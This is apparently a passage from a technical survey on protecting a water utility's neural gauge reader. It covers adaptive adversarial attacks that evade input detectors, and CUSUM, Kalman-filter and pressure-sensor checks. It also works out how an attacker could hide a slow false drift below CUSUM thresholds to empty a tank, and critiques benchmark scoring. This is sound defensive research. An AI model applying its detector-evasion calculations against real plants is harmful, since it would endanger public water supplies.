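A credible test gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector, including its threshold. The attack must try to cause a wrong answer and avoid being flagged at the same time, as in the final tests in *GraphRectify* (2026). *GraphRectify* also cites AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, as evidence of how much the choice and configuration of an attack matter. The tester should try several methods, including some that need no gradients, and report both the worst and average results. The threshold must stay at a setting with an acceptable false-positive rate.

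The tester should also relax the limits on the attacker until an attack succeeds. If an attacker with no limits still fails, the attack probably has a bug. Ideally, someone other than the detector's designers runs the test.

Defenses should also be tested against attackers with less knowledge. According to *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), most successful adaptive attacks assume full access to the model, and there has been little work on attackers who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. An intruder at a water station might well have only that level of access.

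The systems in this section fall short of these requirements to different degrees. Cai and Koutsoukos left adaptive attacks to future work, and Sateesan and Dushku excluded them. Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knows the threshold and weakens the disturbance until the input is no longer flagged. In 500 trials for each of three attacks, no input both fooled the model and escaped detection. But the test was weak, because the attacker only adjusted the strength of a standard attack and never searched for an input that would do both.

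CITADEL had the most thorough test, and the results were mixed. The table shows the worst published result for each kind of attack, always at the largest disturbance tested.

| Attacker | Worst case | Share of jamming missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of all the models | Sweeping jamming | 0.57% |
| Attacks built on substitute models | Withheld burst jamming | 1.95% |
| Repeated queries | Withheld burst jamming | 11.7% |
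| Magmaw, a published attack generator | Sweeping jamming | 57.9% |

Magmaw worked without access to CITADEL's models. An attacker with full knowledge could also use Magmaw, so 0.57% greatly understates what such an attacker could achieve. At half the maximum disturbance, Magmaw still hid 16.3% of sweeping jamming, though it averaged 4.2% across four kinds of jamming.

Most of these misses happened in the first stage. Bouferroum and colleagues regard the second stage as the real security boundary because it catches almost all inputs of this kind that it receives, but it never receives the ones the first stage misses. A plant with enough computing power could send every window to the second stage. Doing so barely changed detection in ordinary tests, but it would remove most of the savings in computation. All the evasion tests were digital, and an attack sent through a real transmitter might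 evade detection less often.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) presents a detector that looks for the repeated, similar queries an attacker makes while developing an attack. An existing adaptive attack succeeded against it only by adding a lot of noise. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would face the same difficulty, but one attack isn't enough to establish this, and the history of these defences is a reason to wait for more tests.

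Two general defences have withstood adaptive testing, and both try to keep the model's answer correct rather than detect manipulated inputs. Adversarial training includes attacked examples in the training data. It usually reduces accuracy somewhat on normal inputs and doesn't protect well against other kinds of attack. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This can give a mathematical proof that no disturbance below a certain size would change the answer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that this size is typically smaller than a disturbance people can see. Running the model so many times is also a burden for a small device.

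*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against printed patches, the closest evidence for a strip taped to the gauge board. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, but had little effect on another, PAD. Certified defences come with a proof that holds only for the attacks it assumes, such as patches up to a given size. A supplier who offers a certified defence should state that size so that the utility can compare it with the largest strip someone could fit on its gauge board.

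## Checking outputs against physics and independent sensors

A tank's water level can rise or fall only as fast as the pump and the town's demand allow. The water utility can therefore compare the gauge reader's output with the level calculated from measured flows. This check doesn't require access to the image or the neural network, so it can catch a wrong reading whether the cause is a backdoor, a damaged weight, algae or a replayed video.

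### Predicting the water level

In a time Δt, the pump adds a volume Qᵢₙ·Δt to the tank and the town removes Qₒᵤₜ·Δt. A tank with straight walls and area A holds a volume A·h when the level is h. Dividing the net volume by the area gives the change in level, so the new level is

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + (Qᵢₙ − Qₒᵤₜ)·Δt/A

where k counts the time steps. The residual is the camera model's reading minus this prediction.

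Suppose the tank has an area of 50 square metres, the pump delivers 0.5 cubic metres a minute and the town draws 0.3. The level rises by 4 millimetres a minute when the pump is on and falls by 6 millimetres a minute when it is off. If the network's output jumps from 1.2 metres to 2.8, the residual is about 1.6 metres. A real rise of that size would take 80 cubic metres of water, which would take at least 160 minutes to pump.

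Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, used the same equation for a tank in a room-sized experimental water treatment plant. Their pump and valve were either on or off, so they could treat each flow as a known constant or zero. Using pump commands instead of flow meters saves the cost of the meters, but a worn pump that delivers less than its rated flow will then also produce residuals.

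A large residual shows that the readings and the flows disagree, but not which is wrong. A leak, a fouled flow meter and a false camera reading can all produce similar residuals. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, argue that separating attacks from faults is often impractical in real time, and that monitoring should cover both.

### Estimating the level with a Kalman filter

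The prediction needs a starting level. The last camera reading is the obvious choice, but any error in that reading goes straight into the prediction. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate instead, and corrects it by only part of each residual. For the tank, the steps are:

- Predict the level: pₖ = xₖ₋₁ + (Qᵢₙ − Qₒᵤₜ)·Δt/A
- Calculate the residual: rₖ = yₖ − pₖ
- Calculate the gain: G = V/(V + R)
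- Correct the estimate: xₖ = pₖ + G·rₖ
- Update the uncertainty for the next prediction: V becomes (1 − G)·V + W

Here x is the estimated level, y is the camera reading and V is the variance of the error in the prediction. R is the variance of the error in a camera reading, and W is the variance that errors in the flows add at each step. The gain is higher when the flow meters are poor and lower when the camera is noisy. A lower gain makes the estimate follow the flows more closely.

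Suppose the device averages each minute's 60 readings into one value, with R = 20 mm² and W = 1 mm². V then settles at 5 mm² and the gain at 0.2. The residual's variance is V + R = 25 mm², so its standard deviation, σ, is 5 mm.

Restarting from each camera reading would give a standard deviation of 6.4 millimetres. It would also make neighbouring residuals correlated, because a reading that is too high makes one residual too high and the next too low. The tests below assume independent residuals, which the filter produces if the model and the two variances are right. The calculation takes a handful of multiplications a minute, which a small microcontroller can easily do.

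### The chi-squared test

The chi-squared test judges each residual separately. For one sensor, it divides the squared residual by its normal variance:

d = r²/(V + R)

For several sensors, r is a list of residuals and the formula becomes d = rᵀC⁻¹r, where the matrix C holds their variances and covariances. If the residuals are normally distributed, d follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors. For one sensor, d exceeds 6.63 in 1% of readings when nothing is wrong. A threshold of 6.63 therefore flags residuals larger than about 13 millimetres in either direction, and produces about 14 false flags a day at one reading a minute.

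The test is good at catching jumps. A single false frame showing 2.8 metres when the level is 1.2 shifts the average for that minute by 27 millimetres, which is enough to trigger a flag. The test is poor at catching a small error that lasts, because it checks each residual without using earlier ones.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the residuals after subtracting an allowance a from each:

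Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + rₖ − a)

The detector raises an alarm when the running sum S exceeds a threshold, then resets S to zero. Normal residuals average zero, so subtracting the allowance at each step keeps pulling the sum back down. This one-sided version responds only to readings above the prediction, which is the dangerous direction for the water utility because a reading that is too high keeps the pump off.

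Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give Siegmund's approximation for the average number of readings before an alarm. With an allowance of 0.5σ and a threshold of H standard deviations, let b = H + 1.166. The average is then

2(eᵇ − b − 1)

when nothing is wrong, and

2(e⁻ᵇ + b − 1)

when the residuals have shifted upwards by 1σ. For the tank, the allowance is 2.5 millimetres. The table compares two thresholds, and the last column shows how long a limit on single residuals would take if the utility set it to give the same rate of false alarms.

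| CUSUM threshold | Average time between false alarms | CUSUM's time to detect a 1σ shift | Single-residual limit's time to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5σ (25 mm) | 16 hours | 10 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 8.8σ (44 mm) | 30 days | 18 minutes | 16 hours |

Raising the threshold from 5σ to 8.8σ adds eight minutes of delay and makes false alarms about 45 times rarer. The utility could run a second CUSUM for readings below the prediction, but this would double the number of false alarms. It also makes sense to run a chi-squared test alongside, because the single false frame described above would raise the sum to only about 24 millimetres, just short of the 5σ threshold.

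If, for example, an intruder keeps replaying one image while the pump is off, the reported level stays constant while the town's water use lowers the actual level by 6 millimetres a minute. Ignoring noise, the residuals from the Kalman filter grow each minute, and the CUSUM with the higher threshold raises an alarm in the fifth minute. If each prediction instead starts from the last reading, the residual stays at 6 millimetres and the alarm takes 13 minutes.

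The times in the table assume that the residuals are independent and normally distributed, with a known average and standard deviation. Standard software, including the package Knoth (2024) describes in *Package ‘spc’*, makes the same assumptions. Real residuals often violate them. If neighbouring residuals had a correlation of 0.5, fading as they got further apart in time, the 8.8σ threshold would, by a rough calculation, produce a false alarm every few hours instead of every 30 days. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) cites work on this problem from the early 1990s.

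Small lasting errors in the flow meters cause similar problems. Suppose the outflow meter reads 5% too high. The prediction then falls 0.3 millimetres a minute too fast, and the filter's residuals settle at an average of 1.5 millimetres. By Siegmund's formula, the time between false alarms drops from 30 days to about 10 hours. The utility should therefore use the formula as a starting point and set the threshold from several weeks of its own residuals.

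### The largest error that raises no alarm

An attacker who controls the reported level and knows the detector can choose values that never cross the threshold. Urbina and colleagues worked out which of these values do the most damage. If the detector limits single residuals, the attacker reports the prediction plus the whole limit at every step. With CUSUM, the attacker can raise the running sum to the threshold once, but after that can add only the allowance to the prediction at each step.

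If each prediction starts from the last reported value, the false reading becomes part of the next prediction, and the error builds up. With an allowance of 2.5 millimetres, the attacker can add 2.5 millimetres of error a minute, or 15 centimetres an hour, without CUSUM's sum ever growing.

This is enough to empty the tank. Suppose the tank is full at 3.5 metres, the pump is off and the true level falls by 6 millimetres a minute, but the attacker reports a fall of 3.5 millimetres a minute. The reported level takes nine and a half hours to reach 1.5 metres, where the PLC starts the pump, and by then the tank holds about 7 centimetres of water.

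The Kalman filter slows the attack because each false residual moves its estimate by only a fifth of the residual. A constant residual of 2.5 millimetres now hides a drift of 0.5 millimetres a minute, or 3 centimetres an hour. In the same attack, the pump would start with about 1.3 metres left in the tank.

Checking the balance over a longer period tightens the limit further. The utility compares the change in the reported level over an hour with the total inflow and outflow over the same hour. Random flow errors add 60 mm² of variance, and the camera readings at the start and end add 40 mm². The standard deviation is therefore 10 millimetres, so the 15 centimetres that CUSUM missed would be 15 standard deviations. Over a day, the standard deviation is only about 38 millimetres because random errors partly cancel.

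Lasting errors don't cancel. An outflow meter that reads 1% too high puts the daily balance out by nearly 9 centimetres, so the utility has to calibrate its meters or accept a wider limit. A daily balance also comes too late to stop a fast attack.

An independent level sensor limits the total error, not just how fast it grows. A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank measures the weight of the water above it, about 9.8 kilopascals for each metre of depth. If its readings have a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, the difference between them and the camera's has a standard deviation of about 11 millimetres. The table shows how much error an attacker who controls only the camera reading could hide. The CUSUM figures leave out the single jump at the start, and the figures for the other checks assume a limit of four standard deviations and no lasting meter errors.

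| Check | Hidden error after one hour | Hidden error after one day |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, prediction restarts from the last reading | 15 cm | More than the tank's height |
| CUSUM with the Kalman filter | 3 cm | 72 cm |
| Hourly balance | 4 cm | 96 cm |
| Daily balance | No check yet | 15 cm |
| Pressure sensor | 4 cm | 4 cm |

The pressure sensor gives this protection only if the attacker can't change its readings too. Wiring it directly to the PLC prevents an intruder who has taken over the edge device from changing them. A second camera running the same network would add much less protection, because the same backdoor, bug or fog could cause errors in both.

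When two sensors disagree, it may not be clear which one is wrong. With three, the PLC can use the middle value, which stays sensible as long as only one sensor fails. This requires buying two more instruments for each of the 200 stations, calibrating them and keeping them free of ice and sediment. A float switch that closes at a fixed low level is a cheaper compromise. It can't confirm a reading of 2.8 metres, only show that the reading is wrong when the tank is nearly empty.

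An attacker can set off alarms and still go unnoticed. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) also considers "hidden attacks", which set off alarms exactly as often as normal noise does. The attacker can exceed the limit now and then, relying on staff to treat each alarm as false. The weekly number of alarms would look normal, so staff have to investigate individual alarms, which they can do only if there are few.

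The same reasoning can produce a warning before anything has gone wrong. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) proposes estimating how soon an undetected attack could bring a system into an unsafe state, and giving a stronger warning as that time gets shorter. The warning means that the system is vulnerable, not that it is under attack.

### Measuring detectors by the damage they allow

Detection rates are of little use for evaluating detectors against an attacker who adapts. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who always stays below the threshold is never detected, so the detection rate is zero at every setting for both good and bad detectors. They propose plotting the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. A better detector allows less deviation at the same false-alarm rate.

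The PLC in the researchers' tank closed the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres. To cause an overflow, an attacker who under-reported the rise therefore had to hide 30 centimetres of water. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. A limit on single residuals prevented an overflow only at settings that caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented an overflow at a setting that caused a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

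That number of false alarms comes to eight or nine a day for one tank, though Urbina and colleagues call it tolerable. The figure comes from an eight-hour run without attacks, which would have contained about three false alarms. The comparison between the two tests is more convincing than the exact figure, because CUSUM also performed better on data from a working water utility and in simulations of a power grid.

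Another experiment shows that ordinary attack tests can mislead, because attackers may adapt to the detector. The plant doses water with acid when its pH, a measure of acidity, rises above 7.05. In one attack, the acid pump ignored the command to stop but reported that it had stopped. CUSUM caught this, but the limit on single residuals didn't. CUSUM with a simple linear model of the process caught every attack in the first round of tests. When the attackers adapted to the detector, they could push the pH below 5, where the water damages the plant's filters and pipes, in under three minutes, even against a more elaborate linear model. The most detailed nonlinear model delayed them for more than five minutes, which helps but doesn't solve the problem.

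The choice of model also mattered in the power grid simulations, where models that used both control commands and past readings reduced the possible deviation by about a factor of ten compared with models that used past readings alone. The attacker in these simulations manipulated the equipment but not the sensors. Including the commands probably helped because a model given the command can predict its effect and so detect when the equipment does something else. On the utility's data, adding a second, closely correlated signal to the model also reduced the deviation if the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

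Manipulating a pump or generator undetected is harder than manipulating a sensor, because the attacker has to predict how the whole process will respond. In the grid simulations, a controller that reacted to the accumulated error as well as the current error eventually cancelled the effect of a hidden attack on the equipment, but not the effect of false sensor readings.

These checks all fail against an attacker who controls all the sensors and equipment, because the attacker can report exactly what the model predicts while the plant does something else. At a water station, one separately wired sensor may be enough to prevent this.

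### Hand-written and learned invariants

An invariant is a rule that should hold whenever the plant works normally. For the gauge reader, an engineer might write:

- If the pump is off and the inlet valve is shut, the level must not rise.
- If the pump has run for a minute, the inflow meter must show at least 0.4 cubic metres a minute.
- If the reported level has been below 1.5 metres for a minute, the pump must be on.

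Rules like these need no training data, and an operator can see at once which one the plant has broken. But they take work to write and keep up to date, and someone has to know how each controller works. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) report in *SRLR* that several state-owned operators classify their PLC code as confidential, and that some suppliers don't show the code even to the operator.

One system learns a programmable logic controller's rules from its inputs and outputs. It uses symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces the data. A neural network proposes formulas and gets a higher reward for those with smaller errors, which steers its next proposals. The system can also split the data between several operating modes and find a formula for each, assuming that the controller stays in a mode for some time before switching. A monitor then flags any output that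 doesn't match the formula for its mode.

Zhou and colleagues report that the recovered formulas were up to 39% more accurate than those of existing methods in some difficult settings. They also tested the method on a power distribution grid with hundreds of voltage regulators. It is not meant for complicated logic with memory or dozens of branches, and these limits matter at a water station. The pump's rule is a simple case of logic with memory, because at 2 metres the pump may be on or off depending on whether the level last passed 1.5 or 3.5 metres.

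The method also assumes that the sensor readings are true. If the network falsely reports 2.8 metres and the PLC leaves the pump off, the PLC has still followed its rule. An invariant that links the level to the pump command can therefore reveal an altered PLC, but not a false level. Detecting a false level requires an invariant that links the level to a flow or another sensor.

Learned rules also depend on what happened during data collection. If nobody opened the emergency drain in those months, the monitor may learn that the level never falls quickly, and raise a false alarm the first time the town draws water to fight a fire. An engineer should read the learned rules and delete any that reflect only coincidences. This is practical with short formulas, but much less so with the neural networks that some detectors use to predict a plant's behaviour.

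### Physical watermarking

A recording from last week can pass the flow check if the pump and the town behave much as they did then. Physical watermarking makes that unlikely. The utility adds small, random, secret changes to its control signals and checks that their effects appear in the readings.

Suppose the pump has adjustable speed, and each hour the controller randomly runs it 10% faster or 10% slower than usual. After an hour, the level should be 6 centimetres higher or lower than it would have been at normal speed. The hourly balance has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, so the effect is easy to see. A replayed recording from last week, made under the same scheme, would reflect last week's random choices. Those choices would have only a 1 in 32 chance of matching this week's for five hours in a row.

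Shorter changes are much harder to detect. If the speed changed every minute, each change would move the level by only 1 millimetre against residuals of 5 millimetres, and the check would need several hours to reach similar confidence. Larger changes would be detected sooner, but they use more energy, wear the equipment and may disturb the pressure in the pipes. In a chemical plant, they could spoil the product. The check also works only while the pump is running, and a fixed-speed pump would need a different signal, such as small random changes to the level at which it stops.

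Watermarking is weak against other attacks. An intruder who adds a slowly growing error to live readings doesn't remove the effect of the pump speed, so the check passes. An intruder who can see the control signals can calculate the expected effect and add it to a recording. The random changes in pump speed should therefore be chosen by a device that the intruder can't read, but a flow meter on the compromised network would still reveal them. For a tank, a pressure sensor probably gives more protection for the money.

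### A digital twin with late or missing data

A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a plant and predicts what the plant should be doing. The tank equation with its Kalman filter is a very small one. Larger twins cover many sensors and depend on data arriving complete and on time.

In *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) tested how well a digital twin detects anomalies when its input is late or incomplete. They trained a neural network on normal data to predict sensor readings up to ten time steps ahead, scored how unusual the pattern of residuals was, and applied CUSUM to the score. They then delayed the twin's input by ten steps and removed some observations, without retraining anything. The SWaT dataset comes from a water treatment testbed, HAI from an industrial control testbed and BATADAL from a simulated water network. The last column of the table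 is the reciprocal of the published false-positive rate.

| Dataset and twin | Attacks detected | False-positive rate | Time steps per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, clean | 35 of 35 | 1.38% | 72 |
| SWaT, degraded | 35 of 35 | 1.65% | 61 |
| HAI, clean | 48 of 50 | 0.48% | 208 |
| HAI, degraded | 49 of 50 | 1.67% | 60 |
| BATADAL, clean | 2 of 5 | 0.50% | 200 |
| BATADAL, degraded | 4 of 5 | 1.67% | 60 |

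Kampourakis and colleagues conclude that poor data doesn't prevent detection and can even make attacks easier to see. The false alarm rates suggest another explanation. After an alarm starts, the detector holds it for 10 steps and then waits another 50 before it can start a new one, so it can start alarms on at most 1.67% of steps. Two of the degraded twins have exactly this false alarm rate. If the published rate counts alarm starts per time step, as the paper's definition suggests, their detectors were raising alarms as often as their settings allowed when there was no attack.

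The paper counts an attack as detected if at least one alarm falls within it. A detector that starts an alarm every 60 steps therefore counts as detecting any attack that lasts longer than that, whatever the twin predicts. For independent, normally distributed scores, Siegmund's formula gives a false alarm after about ten steps with the published CUSUM allowance and threshold. Adding the 60 steps of holding and waiting gives about one false alarm every 70 steps, close to the result for the clean SWaT twin.

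The degraded results are therefore no evidence that a twin can work without good data. The clean HAI result is more encouraging, but a fair test would also count how many attacks a detector with randomly timed alarms would catch. At one step per second, an alarm every 60 steps would mean 1,440 alarms a day.

The study also assumes that the attacker can't alter the twin. A utility can't rely on this assumption if it runs the twin on the same edge device as the gauge reader.

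### Outputs with no physical consequence

A physical check works only when the model's output implies something that another instrument can measure. A water level implies a volume, and a train's estimated speed implies the distance it covers in the next ten seconds. Many learned components produce labels with no such measurable consequence. A network might pass a weld that has a hairline crack, or classify a stain in a picture of a tank wall as rust rather than algae. No flow, pressure or temperature changes with the label, so there is no residual to calculate.

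Sometimes the consequence of a wrong output appears too late to stop the error. The cracked weld may fail years later, and a wrong judgement about algae may show up in a laboratory test the following week. The plant can still use these results to measure how often the model is wrong.

For such outputs, people have to supply the second measurement. An inspector can re-examine a random sample of the welds that the model passed. If 1% of the passed welds are bad, an inspector who recognises every bad weld has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss a backdoor that affects one weld in 100,000.

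## Training anomaly detectors on plant data and testing them

An engineer can describe a water tank with one equation, but a treatment plant has too many relations between signals to write down. A plant with 51 sensors and actuators has 1,275 pairs of signals, and some relations involve three or more signals or appear only after a delay. A detector can learn these relations if the plant has months of records from normal operation.

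Suppose the water utility also runs a treatment works where cameras read several gauges. A detector that monitors all the signals could flag a camera reading that no longer fits the pumps, flows and pressures around it, even if nobody has written a rule for that gauge. The utility doesn't need such a detector at its tank stations, where the flow balance and a pressure sensor cover the main danger. A learned detector would also be of little use to a plant that changes its equipment every few weeks, because the old records would no longer describe normal operation.

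### What the detectors learn

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which signals usually vary together. When a pump speeds up, its flow, pressure and power rise too, so one number describes most of the change in all four signals. The software puts the signals on a common scale and stores the strongest directions as the columns of a matrix P. It then rebuilds each new set of readings x from those directions alone:

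x̂ = PPᵀx

The score is the squared error |x − x̂|² between the readings x and the values x̂ rebuilt from the usual directions. If the flow falls while the pump speeds up, the readings don't fit those directions and the error is large. A second score, Hotelling's T², measures how far the readings have moved along those directions, so it catches signals that rise together to an abnormal level. With 51 signals and ten directions, rebuilding the readings takes about 1,000 multiplications. According to *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), process engineers had established this procedure by the early 1990s.

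Autoencoders work on sensor records much as they do on images. They can learn curved relations that PCA can't, such as pressure loss in a pipe rising with the square of the flow. An LSTM autoencoder reconstructs a run of consecutive readings with a network that carries information from one step to the next.

A forecaster predicts the next value of each signal and uses the prediction error as the anomaly score. The simplest forecaster is a linear formula. *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses one that weighs the last eight values of each signal, and treats it as the baseline that any neural detector should beat. Forecasters detect jumps well, but they can miss a slow false drift because their predictions follow it, as does a tank prediction that restarts from the last reading.

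Graph models learn which sensors depend on which others. A well-known one, the Graph Deviation Network (GDN), forecasts each sensor's next value from the sensors it has linked to that sensor. A large forecast error flags a possible anomaly and shows the operator where to look.

The table gives some training times from *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) and *PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026), which combines a sensor graph with an autoencoder. The hardware and data differ, so the times show only the rough scale.

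| Detector | What it learns | Score | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Directions in which signals vary together | Reconstruction error | 1.5 seconds to train, no graphics processor |
| Autoencoder | Curved relations between signals | Reconstruction error | 2 minutes to train on a data-centre graphics processor |
| Forecaster | How each signal follows from its past | Prediction error | 8 multiplications per signal if linear, far more for a neural network |
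| Graph model | Which sensors depend on which | Prediction or reconstruction error | 7 hours to train PhaseNet++ on a graphics processor |

Detectors also differ in speed and memory use. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026), short programs written by a language model scored single signals in about 5 microseconds per reading on one processor core. The neural detectors trained separately on each signal were 40 to 120 times slower even on a graphics processor, though that figure includes their training. PhaseNet++ has 5.29 million parameters, which take up about 5 megabytes at one byte each, more than the 64 to 256 kilobytes of memory that Abshari and Sridhar give for a typical microcontroller.

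### The public datasets

Most research on these detectors uses data from a few testbeds. The best known is Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore that can treat five gallons of water a minute. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes the SWaT dataset, for which the plant's operators recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second for eleven days. The plant ran normally for seven days, and over the next four the operators carried out 36 attacks. In one, they falsified the raw water tank's level reading and switched off a pump to make the tank overflow.

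WADI comes from a water distribution testbed, and HAI from one that connects real control equipment to a simulation. Attacks make up about 12% of the test readings in SWaT, 6% to 7% in WADI and 2% to 4% in HAI, according to Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*

### How point adjustment inflates scores

Published results usually give an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of flagged readings that are attack readings. Recall, R, also called the detection rate, is the share of attack readings that the detector flags. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when P and R are both high.

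Many papers change the flags before calculating F1. If a detector flags at least one reading in a continuous attack, point adjustment counts every reading in that attack as detected. The justification is that one alert may give operators enough time to react. Suppose an attack covers readings 4 to 8 out of ten, and the detector flags readings 2 and 6:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
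|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | | | | × | × | × | × | × | | |
| Flags | | × | | | | × | | | | |
| Flags after adjustment | | × | | × | × | × | × | × | | |

Before adjustment, one of the two flags is right and the detector has found one of five attack readings, so precision is 0.5, recall is 0.2 and F1 is 0.29. After adjustment, five of six flags are right and recall is 1, so F1 rises to 0.91 even though the detector is no better.

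Point adjustment counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them, which inflates scores much more when attacks are long. Suppose that each attack lasts ten minutes and that attacks make up 12% of readings, taken once a second. A detector that flags 1% of readings at random has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰) of flagging at least one reading in any given attack. Its F1 score is 0.02 without point adjustment and 0.96 with it.

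The same thing happens on real benchmarks. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most benchmark datasets and the lowest unadjusted F1. In an illustration from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), adjustment raises one detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

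*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes stricter versions, which give credit only if the detector flags a minimum share of the attack or reacts within the attack's first few readings. It recommends a composite F-score where one warning per attack is enough. This score combines the precision of the original flags with the share of attacks detected, and is 0.67 in the ten-reading example.

Luck can still inflate results on newer measures. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random scores could come close to real detectors under several of these measures. A single random attempt rarely did. When only the best of several attempts counted, affiliation-F1 became easy to inflate after three attempts, and measures based on the ROC curve, including AUC, after about ten. Measures based on precision and recall hardly changed. A team that trains a detector many times should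 therefore report every run.

### Other flaws in benchmark results

Some researchers choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test data. This requires knowing which readings are attacks, and nobody knows that when the detector is in service. Others flag a preset share of readings, which may give the detector information about how common attacks are. The published SWaT F1 score for a detector called Anomaly Transformer isn't comparable with GDN's. Bommireddy and colleagues note that the Anomaly Transformer result uses a preset share and point adjustment, whereas GDN's threshold is the highest anomaly score on validation data.

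Attacks are also far more common in the datasets than in operating plants. If a detector flags 80% of attack readings and 1% of normal readings, 92% of its flags are correct on SWaT. In a plant that is under attack for one hour a year, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

Training and test data may also overlap. Bommireddy and colleagues report an F1 of 91% for PhaseNet++, using 1,387,098 normal readings from SWaT. SWaT's eleven days contain only 950,400 seconds, so at one reading a second their copy of the data probably includes duplicates, some of which may be in both the training and test sets.

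Simple methods do well once the comparison is fair. Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection*, compared PCA with a widely used neural detector on records from 28 computer servers, using the same thresholds and 100 runs per server. PCA performed about equally well, and better without point adjustment. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) reports that linear regression consistently beat recent neural detectors across a wide range of benchmarks. In another large benchmark, TSB-AD, the best method was a version of PCA, according to *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026)

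### The same detectors on a simulator and a real plant

Blakely tested 11 detectors on 53 signals from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, and 143 signals from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium to carry heat. The classical detectors were PCA reconstruction, Hotelling's T², change-point detection and isolation forest, which flags readings that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The neural ones were an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster. The other five learn statistical dependencies or cause-and-effect graphs.

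Blakely altered records of normal operation to imitate attacks, using the same procedure for both processes. Seven of the nine kinds of alteration were possible on both. The main results are for the second of four severity levels, where values are often far from normal but stay within each signal's allowed range, so a simple limit alarm isn't triggered.

Each detector had a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. At one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, that is at most about three false alarms a day. The table shows the share of altered readings flagged by the best detector of each type.

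| Alteration | Plant: classical | Plant: neural | Simulator: classical | Simulator: neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Small setting changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Linked signals moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Growing sensor noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
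| Replayed readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The neural detectors did far worse on the plant than on the simulator, while the best classical result changed for only one alteration. However, the best classical detector was chosen separately for each row of the table, and from four candidates rather than two. Operators don't know in advance which attack is coming, so they would have to run several detectors. If the four classical detectors' false alarms never overlapped, they could total about 12 a day.

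Running several detectors is still worthwhile if they measure different things. Change-point detection measures how fast signals change, so it did no better than guessing when a signal shifted by a constant amount. It ranked a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one because a frozen sensor has no noise. PCA reconstruction separated the frozen sensors from normal data perfectly. At this setting, no detector caught the replayed readings, which physical watermarking is meant to detect.

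The detectors' ranking on one process held only partly on the other. At the 0.1% limit, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.65, where 1 means identical order, and about 22% of detector pairs swapped order. Blakely claims only a positive association, because its statistical significance depends on how one combines the results. The rankings differed more between two kinds of alteration on one process than between the two processes. A buyer should therefore care at least as much about which attacks a supplier tested as about which process the supplier tested them on.

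The study can't show that simulation caused the difference, because the two processes also differ in other ways. The sodium loop was in steady operation in 96.4% of the recorded segments, with no start-ups or shutdowns, and Blakely expects neural detectors to do better in a plant that often changes state. Nobody tuned the detectors' settings for this comparison. The rates are also per reading, so a detector that flags 12% of readings might still reveal a long attack.

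A more serious limitation is that the test period fell within the training period. The detectors were trained on the same normal readings used to measure their false-positive rate, so the test gives little evidence of how many false alarms they would raise the following month.

### Thresholds that stop fitting

Shi and colleagues show that a threshold set on training data can fail badly on later data. They scored the saved residuals of five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI in the same way, using half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the residuals seen in normal training data. They set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, so it should flag about 1% of normal readings.

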